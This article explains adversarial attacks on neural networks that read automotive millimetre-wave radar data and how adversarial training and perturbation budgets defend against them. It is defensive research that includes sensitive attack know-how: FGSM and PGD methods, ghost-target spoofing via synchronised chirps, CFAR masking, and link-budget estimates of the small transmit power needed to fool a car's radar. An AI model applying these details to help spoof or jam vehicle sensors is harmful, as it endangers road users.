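# Adversarial training and data augmentation for deep automotive and millimetre-wave radar networks

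## What a radar network receives and where an attacker can change it

Millimetre-wave radar measures the distance, speed and direction of objects by sending out radio waves about 4 mm long and comparing the echoes with what it sent. Cars use it for adaptive cruise control and obstacle detection, including in darkness and fog. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2023) also describes radars inside the cabin that monitor vital signs or detect a child left behind. Increasingly, neural networks turn the radar data into answers such as "cyclist" or "the driver swiped left". A small, carefully chosen change to the input can make these networks give a wrong answer, as it can with networks that classify photographs.

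Adversarial training and data augmentation are both meant to remove this weakness during training. In adversarial training, the network learns from altered inputs that an attack algorithm generates anew against it as it trains. In data augmentation, it learns from copies of the data with simulated noise, interference or gaps. Both methods edit numbers in a stored array. A roadside attacker instead uses a transmitter or a piece of metal, and the resulting signal passes through several stages of processing before it reaches the array. Whether training on edited arrays helps against a physical attack depends a good deal on those stages.

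### From chirp to range-Doppler map

The standard car radar is a frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. It transmits chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a white paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, gives the example of a chirp that climbs from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 microseconds. A narrower sweep of B = 1 GHz in the same time, T = 40 µs, has a slope S of 25 MHz per microsecond.

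An echo from an object at distance d comes back after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A component called a mixer combines the outgoing and incoming signals, and a low-pass filter keeps only their difference, which is a steady tone with frequency

f = 2dS/c.

This is the beat signal. For an object 30 m away, the delay is 0.2 µs and the tone is at 5 MHz. Several objects produce several tones at once. The radar samples their sum and applies a fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Engineers call this step the range FFT because each peak in its output corresponds to one distance.

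Two tones come apart only if their frequencies differ by more than 1/T. Putting that into the formula for f gives the range resolution,

Δd = c/2B,

which is 0.15 m for a 1 GHz sweep and 3.75 cm for the full 4 GHz. Resolution here means the gap at which two objects still produce two peaks. Texas Instruments' *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (2025) warns against confusing it with accuracy, which concerns how well the radar places a single object.

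Speed needs a different trick. An object approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.4 mm during one 40 µs chirp, far too little to shift its peak to another range cell. But 0.4 mm is a tenth of a wavelength, and the wave covers the distance twice, so the phase of the beat tone turns by 4πvT/λ between one chirp and the next. Here that is about 1.3 radians, or 74 degrees. The rate of turning is the Doppler shift,

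Doppler shift = 2v/λ,

and with λ = 3.9 mm at 77 GHz a speed of 10 m/s gives about 5.1 kHz. The radar therefore sends a whole frame of chirps, and a second transform, the Doppler FFT, runs across the chirps at each range and sorts the echoes by how fast their phase turns. The velocity resolution is λ divided by twice the frame time. With 128 chirps of 40 µs that comes to 0.38 m/s. There is also a ceiling. Once the phase turns by more than half a circle per chirp the radar can no longer tell forwards from backwards, and with these settings the limit is λ/4T, or 24 m/s. A car approaching at 30 m/s would appear to recede at about 19, unless the designer uses shorter chirps or resolves the ambiguity some other way.

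The output is a range-Doppler map, a grid of complex numbers with distance on one axis and radial speed on the other. Networks mostly use the magnitudes. A third FFT, across several receiving antennas, gives the direction of each echo and extends the map to a three-dimensional array of range, angle and speed.

### Spectrograms and point clouds

When a person walks, the torso produces a strong, narrow band at low Doppler frequencies, while the swinging arms and legs produce a weaker, wider spread around it that repeats with every stride. A micro-Doppler spectrogram plots this pattern against time. *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute it, both of which remove the distance axis. The first, for a complete recording, applies the range FFT, filters out everything that stands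 still, and then uses a short-time Fourier transform, which slides a window along the sequence of chirps and takes an FFT at each position. Each FFT becomes one column of the spectrogram. The second, for continuous recognition, sums each frame's range-Doppler map over the ranges of interest and places the resulting columns of speeds side by side, which amounts to a short-time Fourier transform whose window lasts exactly one frame. A shorter window follows quick movements better but blurs the speeds.

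To produce a radar point cloud, a detector has to pick out the few cells of a range-Doppler map that contain an object, since most contain only noise and clutter. The usual method is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. As Yao and colleagues describe it, CFAR squares the magnitudes and slides a window over the map. For each cell under test, it skips a few adjacent guard cells, estimates the background level Z from the reference cells further out, and multiplies Z by a factor α. The cell counts as a detection if its squared magnitude exceeds αZ. The threshold rises and falls with the local noise, which keeps the rate of false alarms steady.

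It also means that whether a cell counts as a detection depends on its neighbours. Suppose sixteen reference cells have an average power of 2 and α is 5. The threshold is 10, and a target with power 12 passes. If one reference cell rises from 2 to 34, the average becomes 4 and the threshold 20, so the target is missed even though its own power has not changed. Yao and colleagues note this masking as a known fault of detectors that average. Variants that sort the reference cells and take, say, the twelfth value are less affected by one strong neighbour, but they need a good estimate of how many strong neighbours there are.

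The radar estimates the angle for each surviving cell and converts range and angle into a position. *Tesla-Rapture* (2021), a gesture recognition system, uses a 77 GHz sensor that does all of this on the chip's own evaluation board. The radar outputs a short list of points, of which a pedestrian may produce only a few. Each point has a position, a radial speed and usually an echo strength.

A network's task depends on which of the three kinds of data it receives. Range-Doppler maps resemble images closely enough that ordinary convolutional networks can classify or detect objects in them. For example, *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) recognises six hand gestures from sequences of 50 maps, using 2,347 recordings of nine people. Spectrograms show how something moves but almost nothing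 about where it is, so they are used for classification. *Robustness of deep neural networks for micro Doppler radar classification* (Czerkawski and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,752 recordings of six human activities. Point clouds go to networks that detect, segment and track road users, many of them adapted from laser scanning. *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik, 2025) adds radar-specific features to one such design, PointNet, before attacking it.

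According to *Multi-View Radar Semantic Segmentation* (2021), commercial car radars most commonly output point clouds. A carmaker that buys a finished sensor may therefore have no range-Doppler map to feed to a network, so results on such maps would apply to it only indirectly.

### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but gets a different label. Closeness is commonly measured by the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value, or by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

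The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. One input to the gesture networks of Ozbulak and colleagues has 50 × 80 × 126 = 504,000 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.003 gives an L∞ norm of 0.003 and an L2 norm of 2.1. An L2 limit of 2.1 would also let an attacker switch four cells from empty to full strength, which an L∞ limit of 0.003 rules out.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, with respect to the input instead of the weights. The gradient gives the direction in which each value should move to make the loss grow. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget:

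x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where y is the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and returns to the budget whenever a step has left it:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))),

where P is the projection back. Take two cells with values 0.40 and 0.70, a budget of ε = 0.03 in the L∞ norm, and a gradient of (2.0, −0.1). FGSM gives 0.43 and 0.67. It moves the second cell as far as the first, though that cell matters twenty times less. PGD with α = 0.02 first goes to 0.42 and 0.68. Suppose the gradient at this new point is positive for both cells. The next step leads to 0.44 and 0.70, and since 0.44 lies 0.04 from where it started, the projection cuts it back to 0.43. The second cell has returned to its original value, which a single step could never have discovered. To reach a particular wrong label, the attacker instead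 steps down the gradient of the loss for that label.

Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, tried FGSM and PGD on a network that distinguishes cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams with 99.3% accuracy. They used an ultra-wideband pulse radar, a short-range type that sends very brief pulses instead of chirps. At ε = 0.01, each attack caused errors on 98% of the signals. At ε = 0.001, FGSM caused errors on 64% and PGD on only 50%, although PGD's repeated steps should do at least as well as FGSM's single step within the same budget. The PGD attack probably used too few steps or badly sized ones, so the network is probably more vulnerable at that budget than the 50% suggests.

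### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the network's weights. An attack by someone who has the weights is called a white-box attack. A black-box attacker doesn't have them and usually computes the example on a substitute network, hoping it will transfer to the real one.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker has to build it on a substitute network. They used an iterated sign-gradient attack much like PGD and counted it as a success only if the network predicted one particular wrong gesture. When the attacker had the network's weights, the attack worked every time, against both a small convolutional network and a much larger one. When the substitute had the same architecture but was trained on other people's gestures, success fell to 79% for the small network and 35% for the large one. When the attacker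 had neither the architecture nor the training data, success was 30% or 19%, depending on which network served as the substitute. They also limited the time for each attack. An attacker with more time, or one who would accept any wrong answer, would probably succeed more often.

A universal attack uses one perturbation, computed in advance, that changes the output for most inputs. Whether an attack is universal is separate from how much the attacker knows. Formally, a perturbation δ with norm at most ξ must fool the network on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the data. An attacker working by radio almost has to use a universal perturbation, since there is no time to receive an echo, compute a gradient and respond within the same frame. Universal perturbations need a larger budget than tailored ones. In Guesmi and Alouani's experiments, they needed ε = 0.05 to reach 90% with both methods, about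 seven times the 0.007 at which the tailored ones reached 98%.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with less effort by changing only the padding in a recording. Ozbulak and colleagues padded recordings shorter than 50 frames with a neutral median frame, then computed a reusable pattern for the padding alone and left the gesture untouched. This changed the output to the chosen gesture in 84% of white-box attempts on the small network. In the hardest black-box setting, it succeeded in 41% or 25% of attempts, more than the tailored attack, though with larger perturbations.

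### Three places to change the input

An attacker can edit the digital array, transmit a signal into the receiver, or place an object that alters the echo. A change made further from the network has to remain effective through more processing.

| What the attacker changes | Stages still ahead before the network |
|---|---|
| The network's input array | None |
| Stored raw samples | Range FFT and Doppler FFT or short-time transform; for point clouds also CFAR and angle estimation |
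| A radio signal entering the receiver | Antenna and amplifier, mixing with the radar's own chirp, low-pass filter, sampling, then everything that follows raw samples |
| An object in the scene | Reflection and the path back to the antenna, then everything that follows a received signal |

Digital attacks are the easiest to study. Ozbulak and colleagues note that an attacker could alter the data when the radar produces its frames, while the frames travel to a server, or just before the network processes them. All three require access to the electronics or the data link, and someone with that access to a car could also attack it in other ways. Valtl and Issakov (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on the Raw Data*, alter the samples earlier, before any FFT. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, work at the other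 end of the processing chain and alter stored point clouds that five camera-radar systems take as input. The radar changes did less harm than changes to the camera images, especially for object detection. However, the perturbations did not follow any network's gradient, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case.

An attacker's signal first reaches the radar's mixer. If the signal copies the radar's chirp with the same slope and a suitable delay, the mixer turns it into a clean tone, and a ghost object appears at the matching distance. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the ghost by 0.15 m, which is one range cell in the example above. A signal with a different slope sweeps through the receiver's band and smears over many cells. This also happens by accident when two cars' radars interfere with each other. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues,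 2025) distinguishes jamming, which masks the real echoes, from forgery, which creates targets that do not exist.

Neither lets the attacker set cells one at a time, as FGSM and PGD do. Those algorithms also lower the values of some cells, but a transmitter can only add a wave. To weaken an echo, the added wave has to arrive in opposite phase, which at a wavelength of 4 mm means controlling the path length to within about a millimetre.

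Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the radar. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) observe in *MadRadar* that all but one of the earlier spoofing studies gave the attacker the victim's settings at run time, and they built an attack that works without them. Guesmi and Alouani assume an attacker who knows the classifier but does not know when the radar will transmit. When they shifted the adversarial noise slightly in time relative to the recorded signal, ordinary attacks with small noise budgets stopped working altogether, and they had to include random shifts when computing the noise to restore an effect.

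An object changes the echo through its radar cross-section, the measure of how strongly it reflects towards the radar, which depends on the object's material and shape, the viewing direction and the frequency. A sheet of metal needs no electronics or synchronisation, but it stays in place. Its main echo lands in the cells that match its true distance and speed, and the strength of that echo varies as the car drives past. If the radar is stationary, the filter that removes still objects from spectrograms will also remove the sheet.

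With point clouds, both physical routes also have to pass CFAR, so a small change in the signal does not always produce a small change in the network's input. A slight rise in one cell may have no effect, or it may push the cell over the threshold and add a new point. It may also delete a point, as the example with sixteen reference cells showed. Zhou, Yu and colleagues consider data-level attacks hard to carry out on real radars because of the processing chain. They chose to study corruption robustness, the average performance under natural and system-caused degradation, instead of the worst case. In a complete system, further processing after detection can also limit an attack's effect. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) describes a tracking filter that combines detections over time, so an error in a single frame does not necessarily affect braking.

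### Adversarial training and "adversarial learning"

Some radar papers use "adversarial" to refer to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which makes the literature on defences confusing to search. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from real data. This training doesn't require an attacker.

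Akhtar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AOHDL*, propose a defence of this kind against spoofing of FMCW radar. One network extracts features from the sequence of echo pulses, another from the range-Doppler map, and each works with a GAN. The system first identifies the attack, then fuses the features and estimates the target's range and velocity. In simulation, the version without the GANs was 99.40% accurate without an attack and 97.52% accurate under attack. The full system was 99.10% accurate under attack.

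The attack reduced the undefended network's performance by less than two percentage points, so a defence had little to recover. By contrast, white-box attacks on the gesture networks succeeded every time. A harder test would compute PGD examples against the whole defended system, including its discriminators. Adversarial training uses no discriminator and instead fits the classifier's own weights to minimise the largest loss that an attack can reach within ε. What the network learns to withstand therefore depends directly on the choice of ε.

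## Choosing the perturbation budget

Image researchers often set ε = 8/255 for photographs with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. This lets each pixel shift by up to eight of 255 brightness steps, which most viewers would not notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020), a review, points out that norms in computer vision stand in for human perception, whereas in wireless work it is natural to limit the perturbation's power. Human perception is similarly irrelevant to a range-Doppler map, since no person views it before the car brakes. The map's values come from Fourier transforms, often a logarithm, and a rescaling that each research group chooses, so the same ε can allow a trivial change in one radar study and a drastic one in another.

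### What ε = 0.1 allows on a decibel scale

For example, a radar map of 128 by 128 cells might store log magnitude over a 60 dB range, from the noise floor to the strongest echo, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of ε = 0.1 then allows each cell to change by up to 6 dB in either direction, enough to roughly double or halve the amplitude. If all 16,384 cells change by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is 128 × 0.1 = 12.8.

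The perturbation can raise one cell's power and lower its neighbour's, so the contrast between a target and its surroundings can change by 12 dB. A target 15 dB above its surroundings may end up 3 dB above them. A CFAR detector with α = 5 needs about 7 dB of contrast, so it would miss the target.

Suppose an attacker adds a false target 40 dB above the floor, covering 3 by 3 empty cells. Each cell changes by 40/60 = 0.67, and the L2 norm is 3 × 0.67 = 2.0. This is less than a sixth of the largest L2 norm that ε = 0.1 allows, but the change in each cell is almost seven times the L∞ limit. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would therefore never include such a target. An L2 budget of 2.0 would include it, but would limit a perturbation spread evenly over the map to less than 1 dB per cell.

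Receiver noise makes the power of an empty cell in a single map vary from frame to frame with a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB, so a 6 dB change to one such cell is unremarkable. If the map keeps this noise instead of clipping it at a minimum power, two recordings of the same empty scene would differ by about 17 in the L2 norm, which is more than the whole budget. The adversarial change does harm because its pattern follows the network's gradient.

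### Linear and complex inputs

Many networks take linear rather than logarithmic magnitudes as input. If the strongest cell has magnitude 1 and the span is still 60 dB, the noise floor is at 0.001. With ε = 0.1, an empty cell can rise by 40 dB, from 0.001 to 0.101, while the strongest cell can fall only to 0.9.

| Values in the map | Largest rise of an empty cell at ε = 0.1 | Largest fall of the strongest cell | Change per cell made by the 40 dB false target |
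|---|---|---|---|
| Log magnitude | 6 dB | 6 dB | 0.67, outside the budget |
| Magnitude | 40 dB | 0.9 dB | 0.099, just inside |
| Squared magnitude | 50 dB | 0.5 dB | 0.01, well inside |

On a linear scale, an attacker can fill the map with ghost targets but can barely change a strong echo. On a logarithmic scale, a fixed ε allows the same relative change to weak and strong echoes. Two groups that train on the same recordings with the same ε can therefore be preparing for quite different attacks if they scale the data differently.

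With complex inputs, a perturbation can change phase as well as magnitude. Czerkawski and colleagues give their networks the real and imaginary parts of the short-time Fourier transform as two channels, and limit the change to ±0.1 in each. If both parts change by ε, the complex value changes by √2·ε, as Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) show for radio samples in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*. At ε = 0.1 the change is about 0.14, which is enough to turn the phase of a cell of magnitude 1 by about 8 degrees. It can also reduce a cell to zero if the real and imaginary parts are both below 0.1 in absolute value.

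Flowers and colleagues prefer to state the budget as a power ratio, because the absolute size of a radio signal means little without something to compare it with. A perturbation that moves both parts of every sample by ε has an average power of 2ε². If the signal's average power is P and the perturbation is to lie R decibels below it, then

ε = √(P · 10^(−R/10) / 2).

For P = 1 and R = 20 dB this gives 0.07. Their signals carry data and have fairly even power, but the power in a radar map is uneven. Suppose 16 of the 16,384 cells have magnitude 1 and the rest are nearly empty. The average power is then about 0.001, and even a perturbation with ε = 0.1 in both channels carries 13 dB more energy than all the echoes together.

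The effect of a perturbation budget also depends on the processing stage at which it applies. Without windowing, a Fourier transform preserves the sum of squares up to a fixed factor, so an L2 budget on raw samples carries over to the complex map. An L∞ budget does not, because a faint tone spread over 256 samples in each of 128 chirps gathers into one cell, where its amplitude is √32,768 ≈ 181 times larger (with the transform scaled to preserve the L2 norm). A limit of 0.001 per raw sample therefore allows a perturbation of 0.18 in a single cell of the map.

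An L∞ limit on the waveform can still have a physical basis. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, justify their limit by the range of the transmitter's digital-to-analogue converter and the radar's quantisation noise. They also check, after matched filtering, that the signal's main peak remains and that the noise floor stays within CFAR's tolerance.

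Standardisation can also make ε ambiguous. Zhou, Yu and colleagues subtract the training data's mean from each spectrogram and divide by the standard deviation. If their ε = 0.1 applies after this step, it means a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.2 dB for log data with a standard deviation of 12 dB. But they describe PGD as keeping the altered input between 0 and 1, which makes no sense for standardised data, where many values are negative. If ε instead applies to data scaled from a 60 dB range to between 0 and 1, it means 6 dB, which is five times as large. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which scale they used.

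### How strong an attacker's signal can be

For an attacker who transmits, the laws of propagation give a budget in real units. The power of a wave falls with the square of the distance. An echo makes the trip twice, out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power. *Radar-STDA* (2023), a study of interference removal, gives both received powers:

P_echo = P_T · G · λ² · σ / ((4π)³ · d⁴),

P_direct = P_T · G · λ² / ((4π)² · r²).

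Here P_T is the transmitted power, G the combined gain of the transmitting and receiving antennas, λ the wavelength, d the distance to the target, r the distance to the other transmitter, and σ the target's radar cross-section. If the attacker has the same power and antenna gain as the radar and stands as far away as the target, at distance R, then dividing one equation by the other leaves

P_direct / P_echo = 4πR²/σ.

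For a car with σ = 10 m² at 50 m, the ratio is about 3,140, or 35 dB. It is 21 dB at 10 m and 41 dB at 100 m. A target that reflects a tenth as strongly raises the ratio by 10 dB. These figures assume that the attacker and the car are at the same distance from the radar. If the car is at distance d and the attacker at distance r, the ratio is 4πd⁴/(σr²), which gives 47 dB for a car at 100 m and an attacker at 50 m.

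These figures agree with estimates for road traffic. Buller finds that a car radar's antenna may receive interference 10 to 50 dB stronger than the echo from the reference target used to specify the radar's performance. The formula gives 32 dB for a reference target of 10 m² at 35 m, which comes from generic radar parameters from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

An attacker needs very little power to match a car's echo. The radars simulated in *Radar-STDA* transmit 5 dBm (3.2 mW). At 50 m, an attacker using an antenna with the same gain would need about one microwatt to match the echo.

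The calculation assumes a clear line of sight and antennas that point at each other. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar Interference* (2026) also models signals that reach the victim after one reflection. It keeps only the strongest path from each interfering radar, and drops the radar if its interference is too weak relative to the noise. The same rule could be used to choose which signals to include in a training set.

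How much a received signal changes a cell in the map depends on both its power and how well it matches the radar's own chirps. The range and Doppler transforms add the samples of a real echo in phase, which raises it relative to the noise by the processing gain. NHTSA's parameters list a gain of 18 to 23 dB for range compression, with 23 dB for 200 range cells. A frame of 128 chirps can add as much as 21 dB, for a total of up to 44 dB. According to *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving*, interference that is incoherent with the radar gets none of this gain, fully coherent interference gets all of it, and partly coherent interference gets some of it.

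The effect of the attacker's 35 dB advantage at 50 m therefore depends on whether the signal is coherent. A signal that copies the chirp and keeps its phase steady throughout the frame produces a peak 35 dB above the car's. An incoherent signal that fills the whole recording raises the floor in every cell to 35 − 44 = −9 dB relative to the car's peak. In practice, a chirp with a different slope crosses the receiver's band for only part of the time, so it raises the floor less.

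Both effects are large on the 60 dB map. If the car's echo is 40 dB above the floor, the coherent ghost would reach 75 dB, beyond the top of the scale, and change a few empty cells by 1.0. The incoherent signal would raise empty cells by about 31 dB, or 0.52, with an L2 norm near 66. It would need only about 8 microwatts at 50 m to raise the floor by 6 dB, which is equivalent to ε = 0.1. A1 budget of ε = 0.1 is therefore smaller than the change a transmitter can make to a cell's strength, but it allows more control than the attacker has, because the incoherent signal raises the whole floor together and cannot push each cell in the direction of its gradient.

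Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, use the ratio of attack power to sensing-signal power as the budget. They study scanners of the kind found at airports and simulate attacks from waveforms they recorded between two 76–81 GHz radars. To hide an object, the attacker needed on average 0.23 times the power of the sensing signal against classical imaging algorithms and 4.6 times against learned ones. With the ratio capped at 0.1, which is 10 dB below the sensing signal, hiding still worked against the classical algorithms, but the learned ones produced images closer to the true scene than to the attacker's. These numbers do not transfer to cars, and they were obtained for an attacker who is synchronised with the scanner and knows the waveforms it receives. Still, an engineer can work out what equipment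 an attack at a ratio of 0.1 requires, but cannot do so for an ε of 0.1 on an unspecified scale.

### Budgets in published radar studies

Most radar studies of adversarial training state their perturbation budgets the way image studies do. The table lists the budgets they report and includes two attack studies that set their limits differently.

| Study | Input and scaling | Budget | Steps | Physical reason for the budget |
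|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czerkawski and colleagues | Real and imaginary parts of a 128 × 128 spectrogram; scale not stated | ±0.1 | 20, size not stated | None |
| Zhou, Yu and colleagues | 224 × 224 spectrogram, standardised | ε = 0.1 | 20 of α = 0.01 | None |
| Guesmi and Alouani | 660 samples of an ultra-wideband echo; scale not stated | ε = 0.002 | 20 of α = 0.0005 | None |
| Ozbulak and colleagues (attack only) | 50 range-Doppler frames with values from 0.31 to 0.83 | No fixed ε | About 200 of α = 0.0015 in one second | Range and rounding of the recorded values |
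| Dorje and colleagues (attack only) | Received waveform | Power ratio, uncapped or 0.1 | Not stated | Transmit power |

None of the three training studies derives its ε from a radar quantity, although Zhou, Yu and colleagues do apply physical reasoning to their simulated corruptions. For instance, when they stretch a recording of someone walking, they keep the speed between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second.

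The step size α should be large enough for PGD to cross the whole allowed range, from −ε to +ε, or the attack may stop before it reaches the worst case. This requires the number of steps times α to be at least 2ε. Zhou, Yu and colleagues meet the condition exactly, with 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Guesmi and Alouani exceed it, since 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 is five times their ε.

Guesmi and Alouani train their defence at ε = 0.002 but test their radio attack at budgets such as 0.02 and 0.05, 10 and 25 times larger. The attack needs the larger budget because it has to work for any echo and at any moment. Their training ε therefore fits an attacker who edits each stored signal individually, although their threat model describes someone with a transmitter beside the road. They also warn that training at high noise levels may reduce clean accuracy, so raising ε to 0.05 might not have been an option.

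### How little change a gesture network needs

Another way to choose ε is to measure how large a change is needed to fool an undefended network. Ozbulak and colleagues provide the most detailed figures for range-Doppler data. They used six gestures: drumming, shaking, swiping left or right, and thumb up or down. Average durations ranged from 1.6 seconds for a left swipe to 3.0 seconds for shaking. They made two training sets, of 1,050 and 1,297 recordings, with no people in common.

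Three networks were trained on each set: a small convolutional network with about 650,000 weights, a ResNeXt with 8.1 million, and a 17.8-million-weight network that combines convolutions with an LSTM, which processes frames in sequence. They classified 74%, 72% and 67% of the clean test recordings correctly. Radar papers commonly report 90% or more, so these networks may also be easier to fool than better-trained ones.

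Every attack had to keep values between 0.31 and 0.83, the smallest and largest in the recordings, restrict them to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image, and finish computing within a second on one graphics card. The table gives the results of the iterated sign-gradient attack over 1,000 attempts per setting, followed by those of the attack that alters only padding frames.

| What the attacker has | Attack built on → network attacked | Median L2 | Median L∞ | Success |
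|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | Small | 0.79 | 0.003 | 100% |
| | ResNeXt | 0.19 | 0.003 | 100% |
| The architecture, but other people's gestures | Small → small | 2.27 | 0.006 | 79% |
| | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 0.24 | 0.006 | 35% |
| The training data, but another architecture | Small → ResNeXt | 2.24 | 0.009 | 35% |
| | ResNeXt → small | 0.24 | 0.006 | 28% |
| Neither | Small → ResNeXt | 3.12 | 0.012 | 30% |
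| | ResNeXt → small | 0.22 | 0.006 | 19% |
| The network itself, padding only | Small | 3.34 | 0.012 | 84% |
| | ResNeXt | 3.07 | 0.012 | 74% |
| Neither, padding only | Small → ResNeXt | 4.67 | 0.010 | 41% |
| | ResNeXt → small | 5.47 | 0.012 | 25% |

An attacker with access to the network needed to change values by only about one grey level. The true minimum may be lower, because Ozbulak and colleagues rounded anything below 0.003 up to 0.003. On the 60 dB map above, 0.003 would be 0.2 dB. No transmitter could reliably deliver such a small perturbation, because the receiver's noise would mask it. Someone editing a stored array could apply it reliably, because the noise in the recording is fixed and the attack algorithm can account for it.

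The LSTM network was no safer. The white-box attack always succeeded against it too, with a median L2 norm of 0.26.

Which attack counts as smaller depends on the norm. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces the target gesture with a set confidence margin. Against the small network, its median L2 norm was 0.50, below the 0.79 of the sign-gradient attack, but its median L∞ norm was 0.02, about seven times higher, because it puts larger changes into fewer cells. A defence tuned to ε = 0.003 in L∞ would not cover changes that large.

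The black-box rows need some caution because the medians include only successful attempts. Attacks built on the ResNeXt appear to need only a tenth of the change, but fewer of them succeeded. The ResNeXt is also several times slower to run, so its attacks completed fewer steps in the one second allowed. The medians show how small a successful change can be, but not what ε would stop most attacks.

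### Where and when change is allowed

The padding attack shows how much a norm leaves unspecified about a perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues build the perturbation by repeatedly adjusting the neutral padding frames along the gradient for the target gesture. Each step changes only the three frames that have changed least so far, to spread the perturbation out. The attack failed mostly on drumming and shaking, because these long gestures leave little or no padding.

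When allowed to change any frame, the Carlini-Wagner attack put most of its perturbation into the gesture itself and comparatively little into the padding. A search for the smallest change would therefore not have uncovered the network's vulnerability to changes in the padding. Finding it required a test that allowed changes only there.

The L2 norm can also mislead about how visible such a change is. Ozbulak and colleagues illustrate this with a total norm of 3.45 spread over 30 frames, which they put at 0.115 per frame. But the squared norms of the frames add up to the squared total, so an even spread gives 3.45/√30 = 0.63 per frame, more than five times their figure.

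No radio signal or metal object could carry out this attack, because the software adds the padding after the antenna has received the signal. Only someone with access to the data can change the padding, and the software could remove most of the danger by rewriting it immediately before classification. Including padding in the budget for adversarial training would make the network use capacity on a problem that has a simpler fix.

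A budget can include such restrictions as a mask, a grid of limits εᵢ that are zero wherever the attacker has no access. Guesmi and Alouani add limits in frequency and time. Their noise must stay within the band that holds 95% of the echo's power, since a filter would remove anything outside it, and it may last for only part of the 660-sample recording. With ε fixed at 0.03, shortening the noise from 600 samples to 50 reduced its strongest frequency component from 3.7 to 0.46, which makes it harder for a defender monitoring the spectrum to notice. The longer noise fooled the network more often, and a budget that gave only ε would reflect neither difference.

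For injected signals, the budget can limit the parameters of each ghost instead of the individual cells. A single ghost has an amplitude, a delay, a Doppler shift and a phase. The link equation limits the amplitude, the radar's range and speed limits bound the delay and the Doppler shift, and the phase is free unless the attacker can control it. The search then covers four numbers instead of 16,384, and each candidate passes through the same transforms as a real echo before it reaches the network. A network trained on such ghosts may not cope with arbitrary edits to the array, so a designer who worries about both attacks needs two budgets.

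The training budget also has an upper limit. A photograph of a cat altered by 8/255 still shows a cat, so the old label remains correct, but a well-made radar ghost can be identical to the echo of a real car. Training a network to label that map "empty road" would teach it to ignore real cars, so the budget must include only changes that leave some usable difference between the altered map and a real scene. Defending against other changes requires information from outside the single map, such as chirps that vary unpredictably, tracking over several frames, or a camera.

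## Training classifiers on adversarial range-Doppler maps and spectrograms

Adversarial training chooses a network's weights θ to keep the loss J small even under the worst change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over recordings x with labels y, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given map, no change within the budget can alter the network's answer for that map.

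PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a network could do well against PGD even though a worse perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues tested this for image classifiers by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Another gradient-based attack would therefore probably do little better than PGD.

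That may not hold for every radar input. Suppose the software adds the perturbation to a map, converts the result to decibels, and then raises every value below the noise floor to the floor. A small change to a cell well below the floor doesn't change the network's input, so the gradient there is zero and PGD never updates that cell. An attacker with a transmitter could still place a ghost target in it.

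### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the standard loop. With one extra step for the valid range of the data (step 5), it runs like this:

1. Take a batch of maps x with their labels y.
2. Start each perturbation δ at random, with every value between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move every value of δ by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
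4. Cut every value of δ back to between −ε and ε.
5. Cut every value of x + δ back to the range that real data can have.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken k steps.
7. Update the weights on x + δ, using the original labels.

The random start keeps the attack from depending entirely on the gradient at the recorded map, since that gradient can poorly predict the loss a short distance away. Step 4 is PGD's projection.

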